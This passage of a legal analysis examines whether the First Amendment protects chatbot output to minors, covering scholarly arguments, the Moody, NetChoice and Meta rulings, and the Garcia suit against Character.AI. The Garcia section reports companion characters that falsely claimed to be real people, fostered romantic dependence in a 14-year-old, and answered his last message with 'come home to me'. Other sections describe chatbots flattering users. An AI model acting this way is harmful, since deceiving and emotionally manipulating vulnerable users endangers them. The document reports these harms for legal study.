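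Salib, who advises the Center for AI Safety and wrote mainly to defend laws against catastrophic misuse, rejects the claim. He argues that people who speak through software choose a message and then build a program to convey it. The designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game about checking passports for a totalitarian state, did this, as did the people who built Twitter bots to repost praise of one politician. The developer of a language model instead wants a system that can talk about anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, although probably nobody at OpenAI knows much about them. Claude, Anthropic's model, may name Paul as its favorite Beatle while its developers all prefer George, and nobody would consider that a bug. Salib thinks any match between a reply and a developer's opinion is a coincidence.

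Salib adds that a developer doesn't gain speech rights in the output by incorporating. Corporations have speech rights so that people don't lose theirs by working through one. If no employee or owner is speaking through the output, the company has no speech right in it either.

Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reach a similar result in *Speech Certainty* (2025). They argue that people speak only if they know what they are saying when they say it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. They conclude that output is unprotected if it comes from any program trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors. Lawfare groups their argument with Salib's and with a paper by David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison, who argue that a model lacks the intent to communicate.

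In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) replies that the law has never required so much control. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, and no librarian knows every view on the shelves. Barthold also notes that when Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, people blamed Google for the slant, and Google changed the system.

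The Pollock comparison is weaker than it looks, because Pollock could inspect a canvas before exhibiting it, while nobody at a chatbot company reads a private reply before a teenager does. The Google episode is better evidence because it shows that developers can shape the general pattern of output and that the public holds them responsible for it, although it doesn't show that Google meant any particular picture. Much therefore depends on whether the First Amendment protects a company's control over the general pattern of its output or only its choice of individual words.

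### *Moody* and the question it left open

The Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) is the best authority for protecting control over a pattern, but it also raised the most serious doubt about extending that protection to AI. The case concerned 2021 laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms filter, rank and label users' posts. Texas barred platforms from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. Both states also required platforms to explain such decisions to the affected user. The Eleventh Circuit kept the main parts of Florida's law blocked. The Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce its law and held that moderating posts is "not speech."

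All nine justices agreed to send the facial challenges back to the lower courts, but Justice Kagan also explained the law, chiefly to correct the Fifth Circuit. She relied on four earlier cases in which a government tried to make a speaker carry someone else's message. Florida had ordered newspapers to print replies from candidates they criticized. California ordered a utility to include a consumer group's material in its newsletter. Congress required cable operators to carry local stations, and Massachusetts required the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade to admit a gay and lesbian group.

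She drew three principles from these cases. A compiler of other people's speech has a right to leave out messages it dislikes. It keeps that right even if it accepts nearly everything. And a government may not override its choices merely to achieve what officials consider a better balance of views.

Kagan then applied the principles to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's home page. Both companies publish standards describing the content they disfavor and write algorithms to enforce them. She concluded that Texas was unlikely to succeed in enforcing its law against those feeds, because the state's aim of correcting the mix of viewpoints would fail even intermediate scrutiny.

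Four other justices joined all of Kagan's opinion, which gave it a majority. Justice Jackson accepted the general principles but did not join the part about the two feeds. Justices Thomas and Alito each wrote an opinion concurring only in the judgment, and Thomas and Gorsuch joined Alito's. Alito considered Kagan's discussion of the feeds nonbinding, because the court had decided only that the lower courts must start again. Lower courts still have good reason to follow that discussion, since a majority wrote it to guide them.

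Kagan wrote in a footnote that the court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", giving people what they appear to want without applying any content standards. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces the footnote.

Justice Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion in full, explained in a concurrence why such feeds might be different. If people at a company decide to remove posts that support some position, an algorithm that finds those posts carries out their decision. An algorithm that just shows users more of what they have clicked on may not carry out any decision about ideas. Barrett then imagined owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts. If a large language model decides what is hateful, she asked, has a human being with First Amendment rights made an expressive choice? Alito raised a similar worry,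 noting that even the programmers who build such systems may not understand the systems' decisions.

Barrett did not answer her question, but a Florida trial judge relied on it in 2025 when she declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The Ninth Circuit cited it the same year in a case about personalized feeds.

In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer takes Kagan's footnote as a sign that chatbots may get weaker protection because they mainly respond to prompts. Barthold, who also filed a brief for TechFreedom in *Moody*, complains that judges have treated Barrett's questions as holdings.

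Barthold is right about the status of the concurrence, and Thayer makes too much of the footnote, which leaves a question open and describes only systems that respond *solely* to users. The major chatbots also follow content rules that their developers wrote and trained into them. A companion app with almost no rules, built to say whatever keeps a person talking, would come much closer to what Kagan described. Even so, *Moody* doesn't fully cover chatbots, because the platforms were defending their right to exclude other people's posts, while a chatbot developer is usually defending sentences its own system generated.

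### Does training a character supply the human choice?

Developers increasingly decide what character a model should have. After the initial training, they may have people rate the model's replies, or write down principles and train the model to follow them. Volokh and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes the second method, and suggest that a model may become a conduit for its makers' ideas if a small group carefully crafts its speech to reflect their own views. Barthold quotes OpenAI's aim to "imbue" its models with the company's principles, policies and human values.

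Salib compares this training to raising a child. A mother who can't stand Aunt Jennifer teaches her daughter to be kind, and the daughter says, "I love Aunt Jennifer." Nobody thinks the mother has spoken, even though her teaching led to the remark. Similarly, a model trained to hold Buddhist values will still discuss algebra and the weather, mostly in words that its developer never considered. Salib allows that rating replies or adjusting a model might itself be expressive, but he distinguishes that from the model's later output.

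The comparison explains why a developer isn't the author of each reply, but it is less convincing as a reason to deny the developer any protection. Unlike a mother, a developer can rewrite a model's character overnight or remove a subject from a million of its conversations. A daughter also has rights of her own, so her words are protected even if they aren't attributed to her mother. Salib wrote before *Moody*, in which the court protected Facebook's content standards although Facebook had not written the posts and did not agree with most of them. A developer's written rules for a model's behavior look much like those standards.

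Training therefore involves human choice, but only on matters the developer decided. If a state ordered a company to make its chatbot more patriotic, or to discuss a subject the company had trained it to avoid, the company could identify the decision the state was overriding. The company would have a much weaker claim that a reply encouraging self-harm was its own speech if it had trained the model never to give such a reply, because that claim would contradict its own safety policy.

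Companion characters fall between these examples. A company may deliberately make a character affectionate, jealous or flirtatious and write those traits into its standing instructions. A law that forbids chatbots from claiming to have feelings for a minor would then restrict a trait the company chose. On some apps, other users write the characters, so the choice may be theirs. A company that proves it chose the traits also risks liability, because evidence that it designed a jealous companion would help a parent argue that it is responsible for resulting harm to a child.

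Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, argues that courts should decide these questions case by case, on the evidence. Courts would consider how much of the training data people wrote, whether the system runs independently of human instructions, and whether prompts meaningfully shape the results. Mwafulirwa thinks the output of current chatbots is still linked to humans. Deciding on evidence is sensible, but the share of human-written training data is a poor measure. It shows where a model's vocabulary came from but gives little indication of whether anyone chose what the model would express. The developer's instructions, rating guidelines and test results would be more useful.

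### The user as author

A user's free speech claim doesn't depend on the developer's intentions. Cass Sunstein has argued that AI is the instrument of the person who prompts it, so a law against the output regulates that person. Volokh and colleagues compare AI to a video camera. Several federal appeals courts have protected the recording of police officers in public, even though the person filming isn't saying anything at that moment. The recording matters because someone can show it to others later. People likewise use AI to draft, edit and research what they go on to say.

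For minors, this claim is strongest against broad bans on access. A 16-year-old who uses a chatbot to polish a letter to the school board is preparing her own speech, and under *Tinker* students clearly may speak about public issues. A law that kept everyone under 18 off general-purpose assistants would burden a great deal of such writing, more than a ban that covered only companion chatbots.

Salib objects that most users are talking to a model, not speaking through it. Suppose Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem wrongly puts cream in the sauce. The mistake is Betty's, since Amber only asked for a poem. The haiku becomes Amber's speech if she adopts it, for example by chanting it in the street. Salib got the poem from GPT-4, and he thinks the same analysis applies to the model's output. He would treat AI as a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker,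 and apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict it.

Volokh and colleagues would protect the tool fully, as courts have protected film and the internet. Their camera example answers part of Salib's objection, because it shows that the First Amendment can protect material before anyone publishes it. But a camera records what a person points it at, while a model supplies words that the user may never have thought of. The argument also depends on the user later doing something with the output, and a girl who chats with a companion about a breakup may have no plan to publish, edit or repeat any of it. Her own messages are her speech, and so is her half of a story that she and the chatbot write together, but protection for the chatbot's half has to rest on her right to read it.

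### The child as listener

Volokh and colleagues consider the right to receive speech their strongest argument. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American who wanted the mail, without deciding whether the foreign sender had any. Dead authors have no constitutional rights, but a state still could not ban Aristotle. If a state stopped chatbots from criticizing the government or discussing climate change, readers would lose arguments that might have persuaded them, whoever or whatever wrote the text.

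Some critics argue that output doesn't become speech merely because someone reads it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares it to a tree falling in the forest, which doesn't become a speaker because someone hears the crash. But a crash has no content to agree or disagree with. A legislature that bans dieting advice does so because teenagers will understand it and may act on it, and this kind of effect makes regulating speech dangerous.

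Salib accepts that listeners have rights but argues that they are weak when the speaker has no rights. His main authority is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the government refused him entry. The Supreme Court recognized that the professors had a right to hear him, but it upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate reason. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the court let California stop journalists from choosing particular prisoners for face-to-face interviews. If those cases set the standard for AI, a state could forbid AI models to discuss many subjects by giving an honest and legitimate reason. The rule against discussing dieting with minors would probably survive.

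Sunstein considers *Mandel* a case about immigration. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Supreme Court protected a foreign union organizer from deportation. Bridges was already in the United States and had speech rights, so Salib concludes that the outcomes differed because of the speaker's status. Sunstein's reading is better supported, because in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) the Court treated the *Mandel* standard as a rule for decisions about admitting foreigners. *Pell* concerned prisons, where officials also have unusual authority, and the reporters could still reach prisoners by letter. A state has no comparable authority over what a family reads at home. The *Lamont* opinion expressly rests on the addressee's First Amendment rights, though Salib tries to distinguish it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves.

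Salib's argument still exposes a gap, because the Supreme Court has never decided how strongly the First Amendment protects a listener when no human composed the message. Humans wrote both the propaganda in *Lamont* and the works of Aristotle.

Age weakens this claim more than the other two, because here the right belongs to the child. Most of the leading cases involved adults. One exception, *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), concerned books a school board had removed from its libraries. Justice Brennan wrote that students have a right to receive ideas, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. *Erznoznik* and *Brown* give minors firmer support, although both involved films or games that people had made. A court could accept that teenagers have a right to read chatbot replies and still let a state regulate more strictly when the user is eight.

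The claim also works better against bans than against required statements. A law that bans a subject takes something away from the listener, while a required reminder that the chatbot is a machine, or a crisis hotline number, adds information and leaves the rest of the reply in place. A company that objects to being forced to speak would probably have to return to the harder claim that the output is its own speech.

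### The chatbot as a product

A state can avoid deciding whose speech a chatbot produces by treating the chatbot as a product. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) contrasts the idea of AI as a speaker with the consumer protection view that a generative system is a product that may mislead or manipulate its users. Thayer compares chatbots to swimming pools, which owners must fence because they attract children. He recommends mandatory accounts, age checks and parental controls, and advises legislators to avoid rules based on content.

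If the claim succeeded completely, a legislature could regulate chatbots for children much as it regulates toys, with only a rational basis. Thayer supports the claim partly by arguing that a chatbot is no more a modern public square than a child's diary is. The comparison helps his opponents, because a state that banned teenagers from keeping diaries would plainly violate the First Amendment even though a diary isn't a public square.

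Barthold objects that books and films are products too. If a legislature could remove protection from words by calling them a defect, it could regulate almost any expression. He distinguishes a coffee maker, whose clock displays information incidentally, from a chatbot, whose whole purpose is to talk.

Courts have drawn a similar line before. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book were not a product under product liability law. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product. A chatbot can fall on either side of that line within minutes, for example by calculating the dose of a medicine and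 then discussing whether life has a purpose.

Defenders of the product claim can answer Barthold by narrowing it. He accepts that a state may regulate a chatbot's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use. A court could go a little further and ask whether the alleged harm would remain if the chatbot had said something entirely different. If a child stays up until three in the morning because the app keeps sending alerts, she loses sleep whether the messages concern algebra or romance. But when a child starves herself on a chatbot's advice, the harm comes from what the advice said. The product claim can therefore support limits on the alerts, but it does little to justify a ban on the advice.

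## 2022 to 2026: design codes and limits on addictive features

The argument that a chatbot is a product works best for harms that don't depend on what the chatbot says. States have been writing laws about such harms on websites and social media since 2022, and most of what courts have said about how to distinguish design from speech comes from lawsuits over those laws. The rulings on the California and Arkansas laws below are all preliminary.

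California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. Under such a code, online services that children are likely to use must assess risks and change their design or their use of data. California's act treats anyone under 18 as a child and isn't limited to social media, so it could apply to a ticket seller or a ride-hailing app.

The act required each company to write a report on how its data practices might harm children and to reduce the risks it found. The report had to cover the company's algorithms, its use of autoplay and any harmful content children might see. Companies also had to estimate the ages of young users or give every user the privacy protections meant for children. They could not use a child's personal information in a way they had reason to know was "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. A service could profile children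 or keep data about them only if it needed to or had a compelling reason to think that this served "the best interests of children". The act also restricted dark patterns, interfaces that undermine a user's ability to choose. Fines ran up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

### Why the risk reports and data limits failed

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the act took effect, and a trial judge blocked all of it in 2023. A year later the Ninth Circuit upheld the block on the risk reports and the provisions tied to them. It told the trial judge to reconsider the rest of the act under the demanding rules for facial challenges that *Moody* had just set out.

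The court rejected California's argument that the reports concerned data management and had nothing to do with content. As Judge Milan Smith (2026) recounts in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the opinion in the second appeal, the act's list of risks made companies consider content, or proxies for it, and give an opinion on whether their own services might harm children. Every covered company had to do this, so the facial challenge succeeded. The court applied strict scrutiny, and California lost because it could instead have encouraged voluntary content filters and educated parents and children about them.

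A statute that required chatbot developers to assess whether replies might harm a child would face the same objection. The objection might be stronger, because a chatbot report would be mostly about words, while a design code report also covers features such as autoplay.

When the case returned to the trial court, NetChoice argued that the act's definition of a covered service made the whole act content-based. The trial judge agreed and blocked the act again. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that order. Under the definition, a service is covered if it shows any one of six signs that children are likely to use it. Checking for some signs, such as cartoons or celebrities who appeal to children, may require looking at content. Others depend only on data showing that many users are children. NetChoice had offered no evidence about ticket sellers, payment apps and other services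 that the act might cover based on such data alone, so it could not show how the act's unconstitutional applications compared with the rest.

The Sixth Circuit, by contrast, applied strict scrutiny to an Ohio law that similarly defined covered sites as those "reasonably anticipated to be accessed by children", because the factors for deciding which sites qualified were about content, the Congressional Research Service reports. A chatbot law would therefore be safer if it identified covered products by their measured audience rather than by whether their characters appeal to children.

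The Ninth Circuit did keep the limits on data use and dark patterns blocked, because they were too vague. California gave examples of material detriment, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. Smith considered these extreme cases that did not help a company decide whether sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings counted. The act also referred to harm to "a child", so a service with millions of young users might be liable because of one child's reaction.

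California borrowed "best interests" from family law, where the phrase has a settled use and a judge applies it to one child after hearing the facts of that child's life. A company would have had to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service. Limiting liability to harms that a company had "reason to know" about did not solve this problem, because the company still could not tell which harms counted.

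This defect is easier to repair than a free speech defect, because a legislature could rewrite the law to name the data that companies may not collect and the interface tricks they may not use. The trial judge had rejected NetChoice's First Amendment challenge to these same limits, and the Ninth Circuit did not rule on it.

The 2026 ruling lifted the block on age estimation and on the provisions that NetChoice had not challenged individually. The risk reports, the limits on data use and the limits on dark patterns remain blocked, as does a 90-day grace period for fixing violations. The trial court must still decide whether the legislature would have passed the act without the grace period. It is unclear whether the requirement that companies enforce their own published policies is still blocked. California did not appeal that part of the injunction, but the Ninth Circuit vacated "the remainder"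 of the injunction without mentioning an exception. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that the state agreed to hold off enforcement the last time NetChoice renewed its challenge, so the act may go unenforced for some time even where no court blocks it.

### SB 976, feature by feature

California's second attempt, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024 (SB 976), was more specific. It restricts "addictive feeds", which it defines as displays of users' posts that a service selects or ranks using information about the viewer. Parents can lift most of the law's limits.

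| What SB 976 orders for minors | What courts have done | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No notifications at night or during school hours | Blocked in 2024; California did not appeal | Neutral, but other companies could send the same notifications |
| No counts of likes or other feedback | Ninth Circuit ordered a block in 2025 | Content-based |
| Accounts that start in private mode | Left enforceable in 2025 | Neutral and well enough tailored |
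| No personalized feeds without a parent's consent | Left enforceable in August 2026; appeal pending | Companies had not shown that their feeds were expressive |
| A default limit of one hour a day on personalized feeds | Left enforceable in August 2026; appeal pending | Same |
| Yearly public figures on minor users | Blocked in 2024; California did not appeal | Compelled speech with no clear benefit to children |
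| Age checks from January 2027 | No ruling on the merits | The state had not yet written the regulations |

The ruling on notifications weakens the case for a midnight-to-6 a.m. limit on chatbot alerts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) found that notifications are expressive, that California's limit on them was content-neutral and that the state had evidence, including experiments, that social media causes harm. The state still lost under intermediate scrutiny because the limit stopped Facebook, but not ESPN, from notifying a teenager at night that her team had won a championship. California offered no evidence that Facebook's message would disturb her more.

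The trial court and the Ninth Circuit disagreed about like counts. The trial judge saw little expressive value in a running total and noted that minors could still see the individual likes. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a separate case from the one about the design code, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) concluded that the rule was content-based because it let a platform say that people had reacted to a post but not how many. The rule burdened speech very little, but it was subject to strict scrutiny and failed because voluntary filters were again a less restrictive alternative.

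NetChoice objected that private mode, which lets only a minor's existing contacts see and answer posts, favors some speakers over others. Nelson answered that favoring some speakers matters only if it hides a preference about content, and that friends and strangers might send the same message. He thought the setting would help because minors could no longer shape their habits to win approval from a worldwide audience.

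### Are personalized feeds speech?

To build a personalized feed, platforms first remove or demote posts that break their rules. Software then estimates how likely the user is to like each remaining post, comment on it or watch it to the end, and combines these estimates into a score. The posts with the highest scores appear first.

NetChoice's own lawsuit failed to block the feed limits. The trial court and the Ninth Circuit both held that whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, and NetChoice had presented little evidence about most of its members' feeds. Meta, TikTok and Google's YouTube then sued separately, with evidence about their own feeds.

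The companies lost in August 2026. They had argued that their feeds express a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bonta*, Judge Edward Davila (2026) replied that the companies decide only to show whatever a user will probably watch and let an algorithm select the posts, so they don't judge what is interesting themselves. If a boy's feed is full of cat videos, that isn't because anyone at YouTube thinks cats are good. Davila called such a feed "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests. By contrast, a company that bans hate speech is applying people's judgment that hate speech is bad, and SB 976 leaves companies free to enforce such rules. He also rejected the claim that the law keeps minors from receiving speech, since they can still search for any post.

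The ruling is vulnerable on appeal. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights, Users' Interests*, calls it a blow to platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. It is also hard to reconcile with part of the same judge's 2024 order in the district court. There he accepted that an algorithm designed to recommend interesting posts probably conveys the message that those posts are interesting, although he saw no apparent message in feeds based solely on a user's past activity and was skeptical about algorithms designed to maximize the time people spend. And the Facebook feed that the Supreme Court protected in *Moody* was personalized. Davila reads *Moody* as protecting only the company's content rules within that feed, which is a reasonable reading but not the only one.

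*A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at a hearing in June, California's lawyers described a girl who had passed out after her feed showed her a video of the "blackout challenge". The state's own example shows how hard it is to separate a feed from its contents, because the feed delivered the video but the danger lay in what the video showed.

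The companies appealed. They said they would ask the Ninth Circuit to block the limits if the judge would not (Dinzeo, *Social media companies seek to halt Calif. restrictions on personalized feeds*, 2026). The judge refused to do so later that month because the companies had not shown that complying during the appeal would cause irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026).

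### Arkansas and liability for results

Arkansas's Act 901 of 2025 defined prohibited features by their effects rather than listing them. It banned any design, algorithm or feature that a social media platform knew, or should have known, would cause a user to buy a controlled substance, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. The law covered adults as well as minors. In December 2025, in *NetChoice v. Griffin*, the US District Court for the Western District of Arkansas stopped state officials from enforcing it.

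The state argued that the law was content-neutral because liability depended on what happened to the user, whatever the content. Judge Timothy Brooks tested this argument with the example of a user who searches YouTube for videos about tying a noose. YouTube normally recommends more of what people have searched for. If it did so here, it should know that the user might attempt suicide, so to avoid liability it would have to treat that search differently from a search for cat videos, solely because of what the videos are about. Brooks therefore applied strict scrutiny to the clauses on drugs, eating disorders and suicide, and found them likely unconstitutional.

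Brooks applied intermediate scrutiny to the addiction clause, assuming that the law was neutral. The clause failed because a platform would have to withdraw an algorithm from everyone if it addicted some users. He suggested that a law requiring addictive features to be opt-in would burden speech less.

He was more receptive to rules about particular features. He thought a state could likely regulate autoplay and infinite scroll, the endless feed that a "load more" button could replace. Limits on either would give users a natural place to stop. He also listed appearance-altering filters, data collection and hard-to-find account-deletion buttons as features a state might regulate with little burden on speech. He considered likes harder to regulate. They may be habit-forming because they arrive unpredictably, but they come from other people, and most users enjoy them without becoming addicted.

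The Arkansas court also found the main prohibition vague, for the same reason that the Supreme Court struck down Cincinnati's ban on annoying passers-by. Whether a platform broke the law depended on the sensitivities of an unknown user and on what a jury later decided the platform should have foreseen. The ruling does not stop parents from suing under another part of the act after a child's suicide or attempted suicide, because the state officials in the case had no power to enforce that part.

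SB 976 survived a vagueness challenge even though its central term is "addictive feed". Nelson explained that the statute defines the term by the information a service uses to choose posts, so nobody has to decide whether a given feed is addictive. The Arkansas law and the design code had described an effect on the child and left companies to work out which designs might cause it. A legislature worried about chatbots can avoid that vagueness problem by describing what the software does.

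### A working line between feature and message

These rulings suggest a rough test. A law regulates a feature if an official could check compliance without considering the content of any post or reply, and if users could still get the same speech under the law. It regulates a message if compliance depends on what the words mean or how they affect a reader.

Infinite scroll and autoplay are clearly features by this test, and private mode comes close, since it changes the audience for a post but not its contents. The design code's risk reports and Arkansas's suicide clause concern messages. Like counts are the hardest case, because hiding them leaves everything except the total available, but the Ninth Circuit treated the total itself as a message. Classifying a rule as one about a feature gives the state an easier test to meet, but the rule can still fail, as California's content-neutral limit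 on notifications did.

Courts also disagree about recommendation algorithms. Brooks treated YouTube's homepage as the company's protected editorial judgment, while Davila found that personalization involved no editorial judgment. But Brooks suggested in a footnote that a state might be able to prohibit algorithms that mainly track how long people watch, so their conclusions are closer than they seem. Users could still find the same videos by following people or topics.

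This test is harder to apply to a chatbot, which has no stock of finished posts. Every video remains on the site when a state turns off a personalized feed, but changing how a chatbot composes its replies prevents some sentences from being written. The comparison with a mirror is also weaker, since a chatbot adds words that the user did not supply and may not have expected.

The same difference affects Section 230, a federal statute that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. In *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, the law firm Crowell & Moring argues that if a platform loses that shield for adding its own material, the First Amendment should protect that material as the platform's expression. Because of Davila's order, the firm doubts that courts will accept this argument. If they don't, a chatbot company could be liable for its product's words without having First Amendment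 protection for them.

### Memory, session length and notifications

Chatbots remember users by saving earlier conversations, or notes about them, and adding some of that material to the model's input. A state could require companies to keep this function off for minors unless a parent turns it on. An official could check the setting without reading any conversations, and the rule would resemble SB 976's limit on using personal information to rank posts.

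A company's best response is *Sorrell*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on using doctors' prescription records for marketing. Davila distinguished that case because the drug companies already had a message and used the records to make it more persuasive, whereas the feeds had no message to improve. Chatbot replies usually do have a message, so *Sorrell* fits them better than it fits feeds. But Vermont had singled out marketing, while a general limit on chatbot memory would apply to conversations on any subject. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny and uphold the rule. The burden is modest because users can supply earlier material themselves, for example by pasting in the last chapter of a novel they are writing with the chatbot.

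Session limits are harder to defend than they look. Federal Judge Davila left California's one-hour default in force, but only because he had already found that the feeds it limited were not expressive. He never decided whether a state may limit protected speech to an hour. A teenager's own messages to a chatbot are certainly speech, and a hard stop would cut them off along with the replies. Davila also distinguished *Playboy*, where many viewers could not get the channels at all for two-thirds of the day, because minors can still search for whatever their feeds no longer show. A chatbot user would have nothing to search after a hard stop. A default that parents can change, or a pause after which the user may continue, would be much easier to defend. Either would still have to apply to every subject, because exempting homework would make the limit depend on what the user and the chatbot are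 discussing.

Many chatbot replies end with a question that invites another message, which can keep users engaged much as infinite scroll does. A state can't ban these questions without restricting what the chatbot says. It could more easily stop an app from starting a new exchange by itself after the user stops replying.

A state that restricts notifications from companion apps but not from other apps has to explain the difference. The obvious reason, that "I miss you" is harder to ignore at 2 a.m. than a sports score, depends on what the message says, and courts treat a law as content-based if the state can't justify it without referring to content. The state would do better to cover every app that sends alerts to minors. If it covers only companion apps, it needs evidence that doesn't depend on the wording, for example that these apps send far more alerts at night.

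### Flattery and a humanlike persona

Enforcing a law that forbade chatbots to flatter minors would require reading the replies and judging whether the praise was deserved. If a chatbot told a boy his essay was brilliant, for example, someone would have to judge the essay. The law would be vague for much the same reason as "materially detrimental", and it might also discriminate by viewpoint, since it would restrict agreement but not criticism.

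A state could also regulate the training that encourages flattery. People tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, so a model trained on users' ratings can learn to agree too much. The state might forbid companies to train models on minors' ratings, or to reward replies for keeping minors in a conversation. Davila's reasoning supports such a rule, because he held that choosing to maximize engagement is not expressive in itself. The 2024 order adds that software trained on human judgments reflects those judgments at first, but less so as it keeps learning without supervision.

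Davila could separate a platform's content rules from its personalization because they operate at different stages. That separation is harder in a language model, where training for honesty, safety and friendliness all adjusts the same set of numbers. An official could still inspect the company's training data and training goals, so a rule about those is more workable than a rule about the resulting tone. The state would also need evidence that the rule reduces flattery. No court has yet ruled on a limit of this kind.

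Davila's reasoning gives companies their best argument that a persona is protected speech. He protected content rules because people wrote them and because they express a judgment about what is good or bad. A developer that writes instructions for an affectionate character with a name, a history and a sense of humor has expressed its own judgment. A persona that the software develops by learning what keeps each user talking is closer to the mirror he described, and easier to regulate.

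Some parts of a persona carry little or no message. An animation that suggests someone is typing could be removed without changing a word of the reply, and a state could probably require that for minors. It is less clear whether a state could restrict voices and faces, because *Brown* protects characters as one of the ways that video games communicate ideas. A rule against telling a minor "I love you" or "I was lonely without you" would regulate the message, since a state could find violations only by reading what the chatbot said.

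## 2024 to 2026: the first court cases about chatbot output

In the fall of 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer, sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which users chat with invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after ten months of conversations with its characters, one of which told him it loved him. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first American case on whether the First Amendment protects the output of generative AI. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), her statement to a Senate subcommittee, reproduces the order of May 21, 2025, in which Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead. The company had asked Conway to dismiss the case before either side presented evidence, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

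According to those allegations, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. Google declined to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some employees warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". The two men left, founded Character Technologies and released Character.AI about a year later. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google, which rehired both founders. Garcia sued Google and the founders as well.

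Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for children 12 and over. Its characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", and displayed moving dots as if someone were typing. When asked, many insisted that they were real people.

Sewell talked mainly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character called Daenerys. He quit his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media for his troubles. His parents took away his phone, but he found it five days later and told Daenerys that he would come home to her. The character replied, "Please come home to me as soon as possible, my love." He took his own life moments after the conversation ended.

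These last messages don't mention death, so their meaning depends on what came before. Garcia testified that her son had confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and that the platform had no way to protect him or alert an adult.

### Why a suit for damages raises a free speech question

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference," and the company cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, according to Courthouse News, a legal news service.

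Damages can restrict speech much as a statute does, because a company that fears a large verdict will avoid speech that could lead to one. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it overturned a libel award to an Alabama official. A jury verdict holding a company liable for what its chatbot said to a child therefore works like a behavioral mandate, except that the company learns exactly what the rule was only after breaking it.

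The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, collected older cases of this kind in a brief supporting the company (FIRE, 2025). In 1979 a federal judge in Florida refused to hold television networks liable to a boy who said he had become addicted to televised violence and then imitated it. In 1997 a federal judge in Texas rejected a suit over Tupac Shakur's recordings. The judge thought a duty to police lyrics would leave only "the most bland, least controversial music" on sale. Courts also rejected the claims over "Suicide Solution" and Dungeons & Dragons.

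The fear of blandness made sense for records because everyone hears the same song, so a record company that owed a duty to its most fragile listener would have to change the song for everybody. A chatbot company can change its replies to one user who has written about suicide and leave other conversations alone. A chatbot also receives the user's own words, whereas a songwriter doesn't know who is listening. These differences weaken the company's analogy considerably, but they don't remove the problem. Software will sometimes mistake a gloomy short story for a confession, and a company worried about verdicts might make its chatbot refuse gloomy stories altogether.

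### The users' right and the company's analogies

Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive speech and did not claim that the characters' words were its own. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman, a law professor, sees an advantage in this strategy because the company could avoid taking a position on whether it had published the words, which might matter if someone later sued it for defamation. But he thinks the company also gave up some of its best arguments, and he is uncomfortable with a defense based on listeners' rights when the listener had allegedly become addicted to the speech.

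Garcia objected that the company could not invoke its users' rights. People in court may normally assert only their own rights, but they may assert someone else's if they have a close relationship with that person and something hinders that person from defending the right. Courts apply this exception generously to sellers. Conway cited a case in which the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men, who had to be 21 to buy weak beer that women could buy at 18. She held that Character Technologies could likewise assert its users' rights.

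This part of the order helps companies that want to challenge chatbot statutes. If other judges agree, a company could argue that a law violates teenagers' rights without finding a teenager willing to sue.

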